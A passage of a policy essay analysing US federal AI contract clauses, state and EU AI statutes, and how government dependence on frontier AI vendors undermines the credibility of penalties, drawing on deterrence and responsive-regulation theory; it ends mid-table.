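# Credible penalties for AI vendors that governments depend on

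## Who sets standards for AI behaviour, who buys the systems, and what penalties exist

Governments set behavioural standards for artificial intelligence (AI) models and also buy those models for their own work. Some standards limit what a model may output, and others require the company that built it to test it, monitor it and report on it. The standards apply to vendors, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models and supply them to governments, directly or inside another company's product. A vendor has more reason to obey a standard if it expects a penalty for breaking it, but whether it is penalised depends partly on how badly the government needs its product.

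A US federal agency might use one company's large language model (LLM), a text-generating AI, to answer benefit enquiries, summarise reports and track programmes. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) cites Government Accountability Office findings that agencies already use LLMs for all three tasks. Suppose staff notice that the model's answers on a disputed policy favour one side, the agency's tests confirm it, and the contract forbids such bias. The contracting officer can demand a fix, withhold payment, switch off the offending feature or cancel the contract. A threat is credible when the vendor expects the agency to carry it out. This vendor has reason to doubt that, because it knows that switching off the feature or cancelling the contract would also halt the agency's own work until a replacement is running.

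### Regulator, buyer and user

A government can regulate an AI vendor, buy from it, and use its systems. As a regulator, it sets rules for every company in its jurisdiction, including those that sell it nothing. As a buyer, it sets rules only for companies that want its business, and it enforces them through the contract. The users are government staff who work with the model every day and lose it if the buyer stops paying.

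The bodies that set standards for AI, buy the systems and penalise vendors are often separate. New York's attorney general enforces that state's AI safety law but does not run most of the offices that might buy a chatbot, so a fine that damages relations with a vendor does the enforcer little harm. The US federal government does all three. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes purchasing rules, the General Services Administration (GSA) puts them into contracts that many agencies share, and those agencies rely on the models. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), describes the government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business, a combination no ordinary customer has.

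A government that both regulates an AI vendor and buys from it has more ways to punish the vendor, but also more to lose by doing so. It can fine the vendor as a regulator without interrupting the service, but its heaviest penalty as a buyer is to stop buying, which also harms the system's users.

### What federal contracts require

The current federal rules come from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The OMB memo that carries out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to write two principles into every new LLM contract. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the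 user asks for them or can readily see them.

The memo is milder on penalties than the order's title suggests. Agencies should make compliance a material condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default where a vendor "refuses to take corrective action". A vendor can therefore lose the contract for refusing to repair the model, but not for a slanted answer alone. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB renews it.

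The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns this into contract language with a series of steps. The government first sends a written notice of non-compliance. The contractor then has a set period to submit and carry out a corrective plan at its own expense. If that fails, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation (which other agencies consult when awarding contracts) or terminate the contract. For now, the scheme excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

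GSA's clause changed more between drafts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), made a contractor liable for the reasonable cost of removing its system if an agency terminated the contract for breach of the unbiased-AI principles. It set no cap on that liability and gave the contractor no time to fix the breach. After industry objected, a June draft added written notice, a chance to remedy the fault and a limit on liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

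GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that binds without waiting for formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it caps removal costs at 25% of the affected order. The contractor now has to make only "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. But the government may suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. The final text therefore reduces the financial penalty and expands the government's power to suspend the model, the remedy that would most disrupt an agency that depends on it.

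### What the statutes require

Legislatures have instead imposed duties that apply whether or not a government is the customer. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, providers must also run safety evaluations, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

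California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from January 2027, has a similar design but a 72-hour reporting deadline. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

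| Standard | Enforcer | Main duties | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | Each buying agency | Truthful, neutral outputs; basic documentation | Termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Contracting officers | The same, plus bias tests and notice of changes | Termination, after withheld payment, suspended functions or a poor performance record |
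| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contracting officers | Reasonable efforts at accuracy; data safeguards; notice of violations | Termination, with removal costs up to 25% of the order; suspension at any time |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Documentation; for the riskiest models, testing and incident reports | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
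| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Published safety framework; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Published safety framework; incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

European fines can take a much larger share of a company's revenue than American ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest subject to SB 53's main duties, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the European maximum is about 3%. The European maximum also rises with revenue, whereas the American figures are fixed. Fines for several violations could add up, but a state would have to prove each violation.

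None of the contract terms in the table has to be applied to military or intelligence systems. However, a separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct contrary to its AI policies. Tillipman points out that it also applies to subcontractors.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, uses "regulation by contract" to describe a system in which individual deals between the government and each vendor set the rules on AI, with no statute or regulation behind them. These deals bind only their parties, who can rewrite them quickly and without the public debate that a statute goes through. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February 2026 agreement in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive announced amendments on social media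 on 2 March, after a public backlash.

Her criticism also concerns who interprets the contract's terms. The Pentagon wants contracts that permit "any lawful use", and the government decides at the time what is lawful. A contractor that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the main federal procurement rules, even that dispute procedure exists only if the parties wrote it in. Terminating the contract cannot undo a use that has already happened.

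Most of this argument is about using contracts to restrain the government, and it does not fully apply to using them to restrain vendors. The government has the stronger legal position over vendors because it can terminate a contract for its own convenience and order changes without the contractor's consent. Tillipman herself says that procurement is weak at limiting what the government does with AI but highly effective at making suppliers comply.

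Agencies can set standards gradually through procurement. They can first score bids higher for a practice, such as submitting models for government testing before release, and later make it a minimum requirement. Prime contractors pass the same terms on to their suppliers, partly because a false certification of compliance can expose them to suits under the False Claims Act. A model developer may therefore face federal terms without signing a federal contract. Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as a precedent, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions, so the purchasing rule changed the commercial market too.

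Her criticism about the lack of outside scrutiny does carry over. If a contracting officer quietly accepts a weak corrective plan, hardly anyone outside the agency will know there was a breach, whereas legislators and rivals can at least point to a published statute when a regulator declines to fine a company under it. The GSA clause is a partial exception, because GSA published its drafts and took two rounds of comments. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, saying the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually".

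### Outputs and conduct

AI rules can govern what a model produces, such as its truthfulness and neutrality, or what its developer does, such as publishing a framework, testing for bias and reporting an incident within 72 hours. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's model duties consist mostly of rules on developer conduct, while the federal clauses include both kinds.

Output rules help enforcers because anyone who can use the model can collect evidence without the vendor's help. Hickok recounts that a coalition of civil society groups sent OMB examples of Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, promoting a "white genocide" story about South Africa and casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Proving a breach from such examples is difficult. LLMs have randomness built in and can answer the same prompt in many different ways, so a few bad answers do not establish how the model usually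 behaves.

The Energy Department's clause calls for "prompt-pair" tests. A tester might ask for a short speech praising a politician from one party and the same speech about a politician from the other, repeat each request many times, and compare how often the model refuses or adds criticism. If it refuses 40 times in 100 for one party and 10 in 100 for the other, that is good evidence of political bias. But the clause forbids the model to "systematically favor or disfavor" a party without defining how large a gap counts, and a vendor can dispute whether the test resembles the agency's work. GSA's wording is even looser. It lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant.

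A "reasonable efforts" standard makes a breach even harder to prove. The government must show both that the system is biased and that the developer's work on the problem was inadequate, and the developer holds the records of that work.

Violations of conduct rules are easier to prove when the rules require a document by a date. An agency can check, for example, whether the acceptable use policy is in the contract file. Violations of reporting duties are harder to prove because the deadline often depends on when an event occurred that only the vendor saw. GSA contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), but an agency that never learns of the violation cannot know that the deadline passed.

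So the easiest breach to prove is a missing or late document, which is also the kind least likely to justify shutting down a service. Vendors can also easily avoid this breach, because OMB set no minimum level of detail for the "model cards" that describe a system's training and risks. Hickok found that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

### How few vendors there are

In March 2026 USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out AI models, listed six suppliers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Hickok adds xAI, which had its own government-wide contract. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing office had agreements to evaluate models from five developers, which Tillipman names as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

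Counting contracts would greatly overstate the number of developers the government depends on, because two products from two contractors may run on the same model. Agencies often buy LLMs through resellers, cloud platforms and software integrators, as Vought acknowledged, and what they can find out about a model then depends on its developer's willingness to cooperate. The military, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks through Palantir's software. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep it until they had a replacement, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites.

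Policy further narrows the government's choice of AI systems. The Department of Energy tells its buyers to give priority to American AI, and GSA's clause restricts foreign control. Will reports that GSA relaxed these restrictions for fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect, but did not do the same for models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers that training produces). Some of the government's dependence therefore results from its choice to pass over possible substitutes for security reasons.

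Some vendors also charge agencies almost nothing. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI charged $1 under a deal running to August 2026. Withholding payment would cost these vendors almost nothing. If GSA's new clause governed an order worth 42 cents, its 25% cap would limit the vendor's liability for removal costs to about ten cents. At those prices, the only contract penalties with any force are a bad performance record, suspension and termination, and suspension and termination take the model away from the people using it.

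## How dependence on a supplier weakens a threat to punish it

The harm an agency would suffer from suspending a model or terminating the vendor's contract depends on what staff use the model for and how soon they could get something similar elsewhere. The vendor can also estimate this harm and use the estimate to judge how seriously to take the threat.

### What it means to depend on a supplier

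In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's dependence on another as rising with how much it wants something the other controls and falling with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. A substitute that would take a year and a large budget to install therefore reduces dependence only a little.

An agency depends heavily on an AI vendor only when the service matters to its work and the alternatives are poor. An agency that uses a chatbot to polish emails depends very little on the vendor, even if no rival product exists. An agency that uses a model to process benefit claims depends heavily on the vendor, unless it already has an equally good model running alongside.

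By Emerson's definition, a vendor's power over an agency equals the agency's dependence on the vendor, and consists of the amount of resistance the vendor could overcome if it tried. The vendor may never need to try, because an official who knows that a service would be hard to replace may drop the idea of a penalty before the vendor objects. Since power in this sense belongs to a particular relationship, the same vendor can be indispensable to a military command but easy to replace at an office that uses its model to draft letters.

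The vendor usually depends on the government too, because it wants the government's money and endorsement. Emerson warned that equal dependence does not cancel out, since two parties that badly need each other can do each other much more harm than two that barely do. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, turned this into two measures: mutual dependence, the sum of the two sides' need for each other, and power imbalance, the difference between their needs.

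Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. According to Gulati and Sytch's (2007) summary of the argument, a weaker firm always wants to absorb a partner that constrains it, but it can overcome the partner's resistance more easily if the partner also needs it. The finding applies only loosely to governments, which seldom merge with their software suppliers. Still, it suggests that two sides with a great deal to lose tend to form closer ties instead of separating, which makes a threat by either side to end the relationship harder to believe.

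### How a buyer with many suppliers ends up with one

An agency may choose freely among several vendors and still become dependent on the winner. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, traced this to "asset specificity", the property of investments that lose value when moved to another use or partner. An agency's staff refine their prompts for one model, connect it to their case files, obtain security approval for it and learn where it tends to make mistakes. Only part of that work would be useful with a different model.

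Williamson observed that some of these investments are visible from the start, while others develop during the contract as people learn by doing. A buyer that began with many bidders can therefore end up negotiating with a single supplier when the contract comes up for renewal.

No contract anticipates everything, so the two sides will have to renegotiate. By then the supplier can hold out for better terms, because the buyer would lose the investments it made specifically for that supplier if it left. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose that switching to an equally good rival would cost an agency $10 million. The vendor can raise its price by almost that much, and staying will still be cheaper for the agency than leaving.

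The same $10 million also protects the vendor against punishment. If the vendor breaches a behavioural standard and causes the agency $4 million of harm, terminating the contract would cost the agency more than tolerating the breach. Termination could be worthwhile only if the agency hopes it will lead this vendor or others to behave better in future.

Vendors can make specific investments too, for example by building a version of a model for classified networks that no commercial customer would buy. Williamson calls this "bilateral dependency". But a vendor that sells agencies roughly the same product it sells to everyone else can find other customers for it, whereas an agency cannot sell its prompts, integrations and staff habits to anyone.

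### Operational, information, security and economic dependence

A government may need an AI vendor for its daily work, for evidence, for protection or for its economic plans. Each need makes different penalties harder to impose.

Operational dependence means work stops or slows when the model becomes unavailable. Tillipman notes that military commanders depended on Claude in this way and reportedly continued to use it in operations in Iran after the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation.

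A government has an information dependence when it relies on the vendor for the evidence it needs to judge whether the vendor complied. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets the company keep control of the cloud its models run on and the safety systems around them. If one of those safety systems malfunctioned, OpenAI would probably know before the Pentagon did. Tillipman (2026) argues that the government's more serious failure was not securing adequate transparency and audit rights.

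Security dependence arises when the government relies on the vendor for protection against attack. In September 2026 OpenAI offered agencies half-price access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. An agency that relied on Daybreak to defend its networks would weaken its defences by cutting OpenAI off.

A government is economically dependent on a vendor when it needs the vendor to prosper, whether or not any agency uses the product. When it announced a deal for Claude, GSA (2025) said the agreement would "help cement U.S. leadership in AI innovation". If officials regard a few companies as the means to national leadership, they will hesitate to impose any penalty large enough to slow those companies down.

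Operational and security dependence mean that a government would harm itself by excluding a vendor, but not by fining it. Economic dependence can also discourage fines large enough to threaten investment. Information dependence weakens the threat before any decision on a penalty, by making violations less likely to be discovered.

### Near-free offers

GSA (2025) announced OpenAI's $1 offer to agencies in early August 2025. Anthropic soon offered Claude to all three branches of government at the same price, and GSA (2025) then announced a deal for Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. Within the month, Edwards (2025) warned in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that such prices would lead agencies to adopt the tools faster and on a larger scale, concentrating power in a few companies.

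Agencies adopted AI quickly. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders for it under OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals, and about 3.4 million people had access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). But access is a poor measure of dependence, because many of those people may rarely use the tools. OpenAI counted a little over a million users across federal, state and local government.

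Tillipman told a webinar in August that she sees a behavioural kind of lock-in in the deals, in which people stay with a product because switching is a nuisance. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. In her view, the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in, where data or software will work with only one product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US procurement rulebook, has long warned about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract and recover the money later. Tillipman wrote in March that the leverage agencies then had "will not survive renewal", FedScoop reports.

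Ordinary software provides a precedent. In 2021, after Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies, the White House asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies its most expensive security bundle free for up to a year and sent consultants to install it. The bundle's list price was nearly 60% higher than that of the licence many agencies already had, and officials had refused for years to pay the difference. When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies started paying for it.

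Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the offer was meant to lock agencies in. They had also advised agencies to save money by dropping competing security products, which removed the alternatives. Microsoft replied that its sole goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies remained free to buy elsewhere. Whatever the motive, agencies that had found the product too expensive before they installed it paid for it afterwards. ProPublica later compared the offer with the $1 AI deals and advised agencies to consider how their costs might grow.

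The first AI renewals have had milder terms than that comparison would suggest. OpenAI's $1 deal ended on 30 September 2026, and its replacement gives agencies a 50% discount on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure usage. The new deal runs for 27 months, with no platform fee or minimum spend (GSA, 2026). The price list in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI) shows a 40% discount on Claude until January 2029. Gemini, Grok and the search tool Perplexity still cost less than a dollar per agency until February or March 2027.

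These terms help the government because OpenAI and Anthropic now earn money whenever an agency uses their models, so they would lose money if it withheld payment. An agency can also stop buying from OpenAI without breaking a spending commitment. But the new terms cannot reduce the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding the work around another model, and this cost will grow as agencies use the tools more.

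### Models inside other companies' products

An agency can also depend on a vendor it never chose. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Anthropic's Claude runs inside Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, all widely used in the federal government. To exclude Anthropic, an official would first have to find out which of the agency's products contain Claude, and would then need the cooperation of companies that had done nothing wrong.

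Embedding a model does not always make it harder to replace. Bedrock offers models from several developers, and an agency that reaches Claude through it may be able to select a different one without a new contract or security approval. A product designed around one model's behaviour is harder to switch, because its maker would have to redesign and retest it. The number of products that contain a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the government depends on its developer, and the number that could switch to another model at short notice would be a better one.

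Goodwin and Salem also raise the case of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nobody can reliably tell afterwards which software its users wrote with it, and even a developer who avoided the tool could not vouch for every component taken from others. An order to remove everything made with Claude would therefore be impossible to carry out or verify, so a vendor can safely ignore such a threat. This is an obstacle to a total ban, but it is not dependence in Emerson's sense, because the finished software would go on working if Anthropic closed tomorrow.

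Changing the model may also leave the agency with the same cloud supplier. Eyre explains in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and that customers often pay "egress fees" to move their data from one cloud to another. Microsoft is also a close partner of OpenAI, and Amazon is a close partner of Anthropic, so an agency that wants to punish a developer may also have to renegotiate with the developer's partner.

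### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). To threaten is to say that you will respond to someone's action in a way you would rather avoid when the time comes. Williamson cites Schelling for the point that a credible threat is mainly meant to deter. If the threat succeeds, nobody has to carry it out. If it fails, whoever made it must either carry it out and accept the consequences or back down, and a sensible target will have worked out in advance which is more likely.

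In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem for governments, now known as time inconsistency. A policy that is best to announce may no longer be best to follow later. One of their examples was building on a flood plain. The government does not want people to live there, so it says it will not build flood defences. People expect it to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the defences.

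A rule for AI vendors can fail in the same way. Suppose a government sincerely announces that it will exclude any vendor that hides a serious safety incident, but its agencies then organize more and more of their work around a model they buy from one vendor. If that vendor hides an incident, excluding it would interrupt all of that work, so the government would rather accept an apology and a corrective plan. The vendor could foresee this when it decided to hide the incident.

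The argument that a government should punish a vendor even at a loss, so that others believe its next threat, is weaker than it looks. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) shows this with a chain store that has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open. If a rival opens, the store can start a price war, which costs both of them money, or share the market, which is better for the store in that town. Fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems like the obvious strategy.

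Rasmusen's *Reputation and Repeated Games* works through the problem with 20 towns, starting from the last. In the twentieth town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town cannot influence the twentieth, and the store will share the nineteenth town's market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights and every rival opens.

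Selten did not think people would behave like this, and called the gap between the logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing". The logic requires that everyone knows exactly when the game ends and what the store stands to gain or lose. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed the second assumption by adding a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If the rivals think there is a slight chance that the store prefers fighting, a store that would rather share has a reason to fight in the early towns, because sharing even once would reveal its preference. Its rivals know that it will probably fight early, so they stay away until few towns are left.

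Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result for predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. They argued that the predator recovers its loss because its reputation for toughness keeps other firms from entering. This answered the objection that predation costs the predator too much to make sense. The reputation is therefore worth more when there are many potential entrants left to deter.

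A government that buys AI can gain a useful reputation by punishing one vendor at a loss to itself, if the other vendors are unsure how much it minds disruption. But each section of the federal market has only a handful of developers, so most of the benefit must come from repeated dealings with the same few firms. Those firms also have to learn of the punishment, and a contracting officer who withholds a payment may never announce it. Finally, the official who bears the disruption has less reason to build a reputation, because that official may have changed jobs by the time it becomes useful.

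### Two conditions for a penalty to work

A simple model brings these points together. The vendor compares what it would gain from a violation with what it expects the violation to cost. It complies if

p × q × S ≥ G

where p is the probability that the enforcer detects the violation, q is the execution probability (the chance that the enforcer imposes the penalty once it has detected the violation), S is the size of the penalty to the vendor, and G is the vendor's gain from violating. The model assumes that the vendor cares only about average outcomes, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million is as bad as losing $10 million for certain.

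In a hypothetical case, a vendor would save $50 million by skipping tests that a behavioural standard requires, and the government would have an even chance of finding out. The government could exclude the vendor from federal business, which would cost the vendor $400 million, or fine it $150 million. The vendor thinks the government would carry out a threat to exclude it only one time in five, because so many agencies use its model, but would carry out a threat to fine it four times in five.

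| Penalty | Size (S) | Detection (p) | Execution (q) | Expected cost | Does it deter a $50m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $400m | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40m | No |
| Fine | $150m | 0.5 | 0.8 | $60m | Yes |

In this example, the fine deters the vendor and the exclusion does not, although the exclusion is more than twice as large. Smaller penalties are not generally better, because a severe penalty can deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out. The exclusion would deter the vendor if its probability of being carried out were just 0.25, while the fine needs a probability of at least 0.67. Here, the exclusion's probability is slightly below 0.25.

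Making the exclusion harsher may not help. With a detection probability of 0.5 and an execution probability of 0.2, the exclusion would have to cost the vendor $500 million to match the $50 million gain. The government could double the vendor's loss to $800 million by extending the exclusion to every contractor that uses the model, but this would also disrupt more of the government's own work. If the vendor then halved its estimate of the execution probability to 0.1, the expected cost would still be $40 million. The fine can also fail, because it depends on detection. If the vendor controlled more of the evidence and the chance of detection fell to 0.4, the expected cost of the fine would drop to $48 million, which is also less than the gain.

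The execution probability is the vendor's estimate of what the enforcer will do, so the enforcer's own calculation needs a second condition. An enforcer that weighs only costs and benefits punishes a violation if

value of future compliance > cost of enforcing + its own loss of service

A penalty can improve future compliance both by the vendor it punishes and by other vendors that see it. When the penalty is exclusion from federal contracts, most of this benefit has to come from other vendors or from the excluded vendor's wish to return, because a vendor with no federal contracts has no contract terms left to obey.

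Suppose future compliance is worth $100 million to the government, losing the model would cost it $300 million in delayed and interrupted work, and the legal and administrative costs of enforcement are negligible. Excluding the vendor would leave the government $200 million worse off, so it should not do so. The vendor would then put the chance of exclusion at one in five only because it may have misjudged the government's losses, or because officials may be angry enough to act against their own interests.

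Suppose that a second vendor's model has already passed its security review and is running in the same offices, so that losing the first would cost the government only $60 million. Excluding the first vendor would then leave the government $40 million better off, so it would have reason to carry out the threat even though the penalty and the standard have not changed. If the first vendor learns about the second model and raises its estimate of the probability that the government will carry out the threat from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected cost of exclusion rises from $40 million to $60 million, and the vendor decides to run the tests. The second model can be worse than the first, as long as it brings the government's loss below $100 million.

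Officials sometimes approve a product partly because agencies already depend on it. In December 2024 FedRAMP, the GSA programme that checks the security of cloud services, authorised a Microsoft product called GCC High, although its reviewers lacked confidence in the product's security. In a summary obtained by ProPublica, they gave as a reason that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" it. Agencies had been free to install GCC High during the review, which took almost five years, so refusing it became more disruptive as the review went on. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by the product.

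The second condition applies less to enforcers that do not use the product, such as a state attorney general. Their only reasons not to act are the cost of the lawsuit and any economic dependence. The condition also applies little to an enforcer that wants something other than compliance. Officials who punish a vendor to win a political argument, or to warn companies against criticising them, may accept a loss of service that no plausible improvement in compliance could justify. Their threats can be credible too, but are not evidence that the government would act as readily over an ordinary breach.

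Complete exclusion is also harder than the model assumes. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. If staff keep using a banned vendor's tools through personal accounts, the agency loses less service than it feared. But the vendor may also lose less business, and the agency loses the data protections in its contract.

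### Do vendors need the government just as much?

Vendors could also lose from a break with the government. The US government spent more than $92 billion on information technology in 2021, according to Eyre. By Emerson's definition, the more a vendor wants this business, the more power the government has over it. GSA is trying to increase that power by buying for agencies as a single customer. Laura Stanton, who runs its acquisition service, told the August webinar that agencies lose leverage when each negotiates separately.

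Microsoft's response to the 2021 request gives the objection some support. The company's president, Brad Smith, has described the federal government as one of its largest customers and "the one that we're most devoted to", and after the Russian attack the company offered $150 million of help. But Microsoft chose this response itself, and ProPublica found that it left the government more reliant on the company than before. A vendor that needs a customer has good reason to please it, but can do so in ways that make it harder for the customer to leave.

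In the model, the vendor's need for government business increases S, the size of the penalty. It does not increase q, the chance that the government excludes a vendor it has caught, which depends on how much the government would suffer. With the same 50% chance of detection and the same $50 million gain, a vendor that puts q at 5% would be deterred only if exclusion would lose it at least $2 billion. Some federal AI contracts pay only 42 cents, and very few can be worth $2 billion to any vendor.

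For now, much of what an excluded vendor would lose is future business. OpenAI says its new agreement extends access to about 23 million people at all levels of government, and a vendor shut out in 2026 would miss the years when those people are forming habits around AI tools. It might also lose private customers who take the exclusion as a warning. These losses would matter most to a developer that relies on government work for its growth, and less to Google, Microsoft or Amazon, whose federal AI sales are a small part of their business.

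The objection is strongest where the vendor has a lot to lose and the agency has little, as is usually the case before an agency adopts a product. An agency that is testing three models for drafting letters can drop one and lose almost nothing, while the vendor it drops may miss a contract covering the whole department. The agency's threat is credible, and even a modest threat should be enough if the standard is easy to meet, such as publishing a document on time. The objection also has force when the penalty reaches beyond the agency's own purchases. For instance, a supply chain risk designation would bar the Pentagon's contractors from doing business with the vendor, as Goodwin and Salem explain.

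A threat to punish a vendor is weakest when the government already uses the vendor's model for work that cannot stop. Both sides may have a great deal to lose, but the government is hurt sooner. A vendor with many commercial customers can do without its federal revenue for several months while it argues in court, whereas an agency that switches off a model on Friday has unanswered claims on Monday. The government can reduce the disruption by phasing the model out, as it planned to do over six months with Anthropic's products in 2026, but this gives the vendor time to bargain.

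The government therefore has more bargaining power before it installs a product than after, and its position improves again when a contract is about to end and a replacement is ready. The near-free prices for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity expire in early 2027. Before then, agencies can ask the three vendors for stronger compliance terms while the vendors still hope to turn these users into paying customers.

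## The enforcement pyramid and the need for a usable top sanction

An enforcer can use both a mild penalty that vendors believe in and a severe one that they doubt. It can ask a vendor to comply, fine it if it ignores the request, and exclude it if it ignores the fine. This escalation is the main idea of responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should adjust its response to how a firm behaves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the theory its best-known form.

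### Why start with persuasion

Regulators and academics had long argued about whether companies obey the law only under threat or also respond to persuasion. Most regulators favored persuasion, while most of the academics who studied them favored deterrence. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the answer depended on the company, and that the same company often responded differently at different times.

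Braithwaite, a criminologist, interviewed executives and followed inspectors in the pharmaceutical, coal-mining and nursing-home industries. Nursing-home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, they said it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Some owners cared about residents only as far as it helped profits. Many people were capable of both attitudes, so a company could look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next.

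People who care about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But punishing first insults those who meant to comply, and they start to resist. Punishment is also expensive. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that a very punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". It also learns less, because staff tell a friendly inspector about problems they would hide from a hostile one.

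Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* recommends an enforcement pyramid. In its example, the regulator starts with persuasion and can escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator uses persuasion most often and revokes licences least often. A firm that keeps breaking the rules moves up the pyramid. Once it reforms, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion, which gives the firm a reason to reform.

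Severe sanctions exist to make the mild ones work. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that the harsher the top sanction, the more of a regulator's work would happen at the bottom of the pyramid, because firms would settle early to avoid the risk of harsher sanctions. They also thought regulators should seldom mention the top sanction. In their example, a taxpayer who has made an honest mistake apologises and pays if the auditor treats him as honest, but fights if the auditor threatens him.

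A severe sanction does little good by itself. If a broadcasting regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, it can use that power only for an extraordinary offence, and the stations know it. Ayres and Braithwaite compared such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons and no army. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator penalties it would use for lesser offences, and using them shows that it is willing to go further.

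### Tit for tat

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) had reached a similar recommendation without assuming that any firm has a conscience. Scholz imagined a firm and a pollution agency dealing with each other year after year. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can be flexible, accepting any method that reduces pollution, or strict, requiring the firm to follow the rules exactly. He based the figures loosely on two California cases and made up the rest.

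| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
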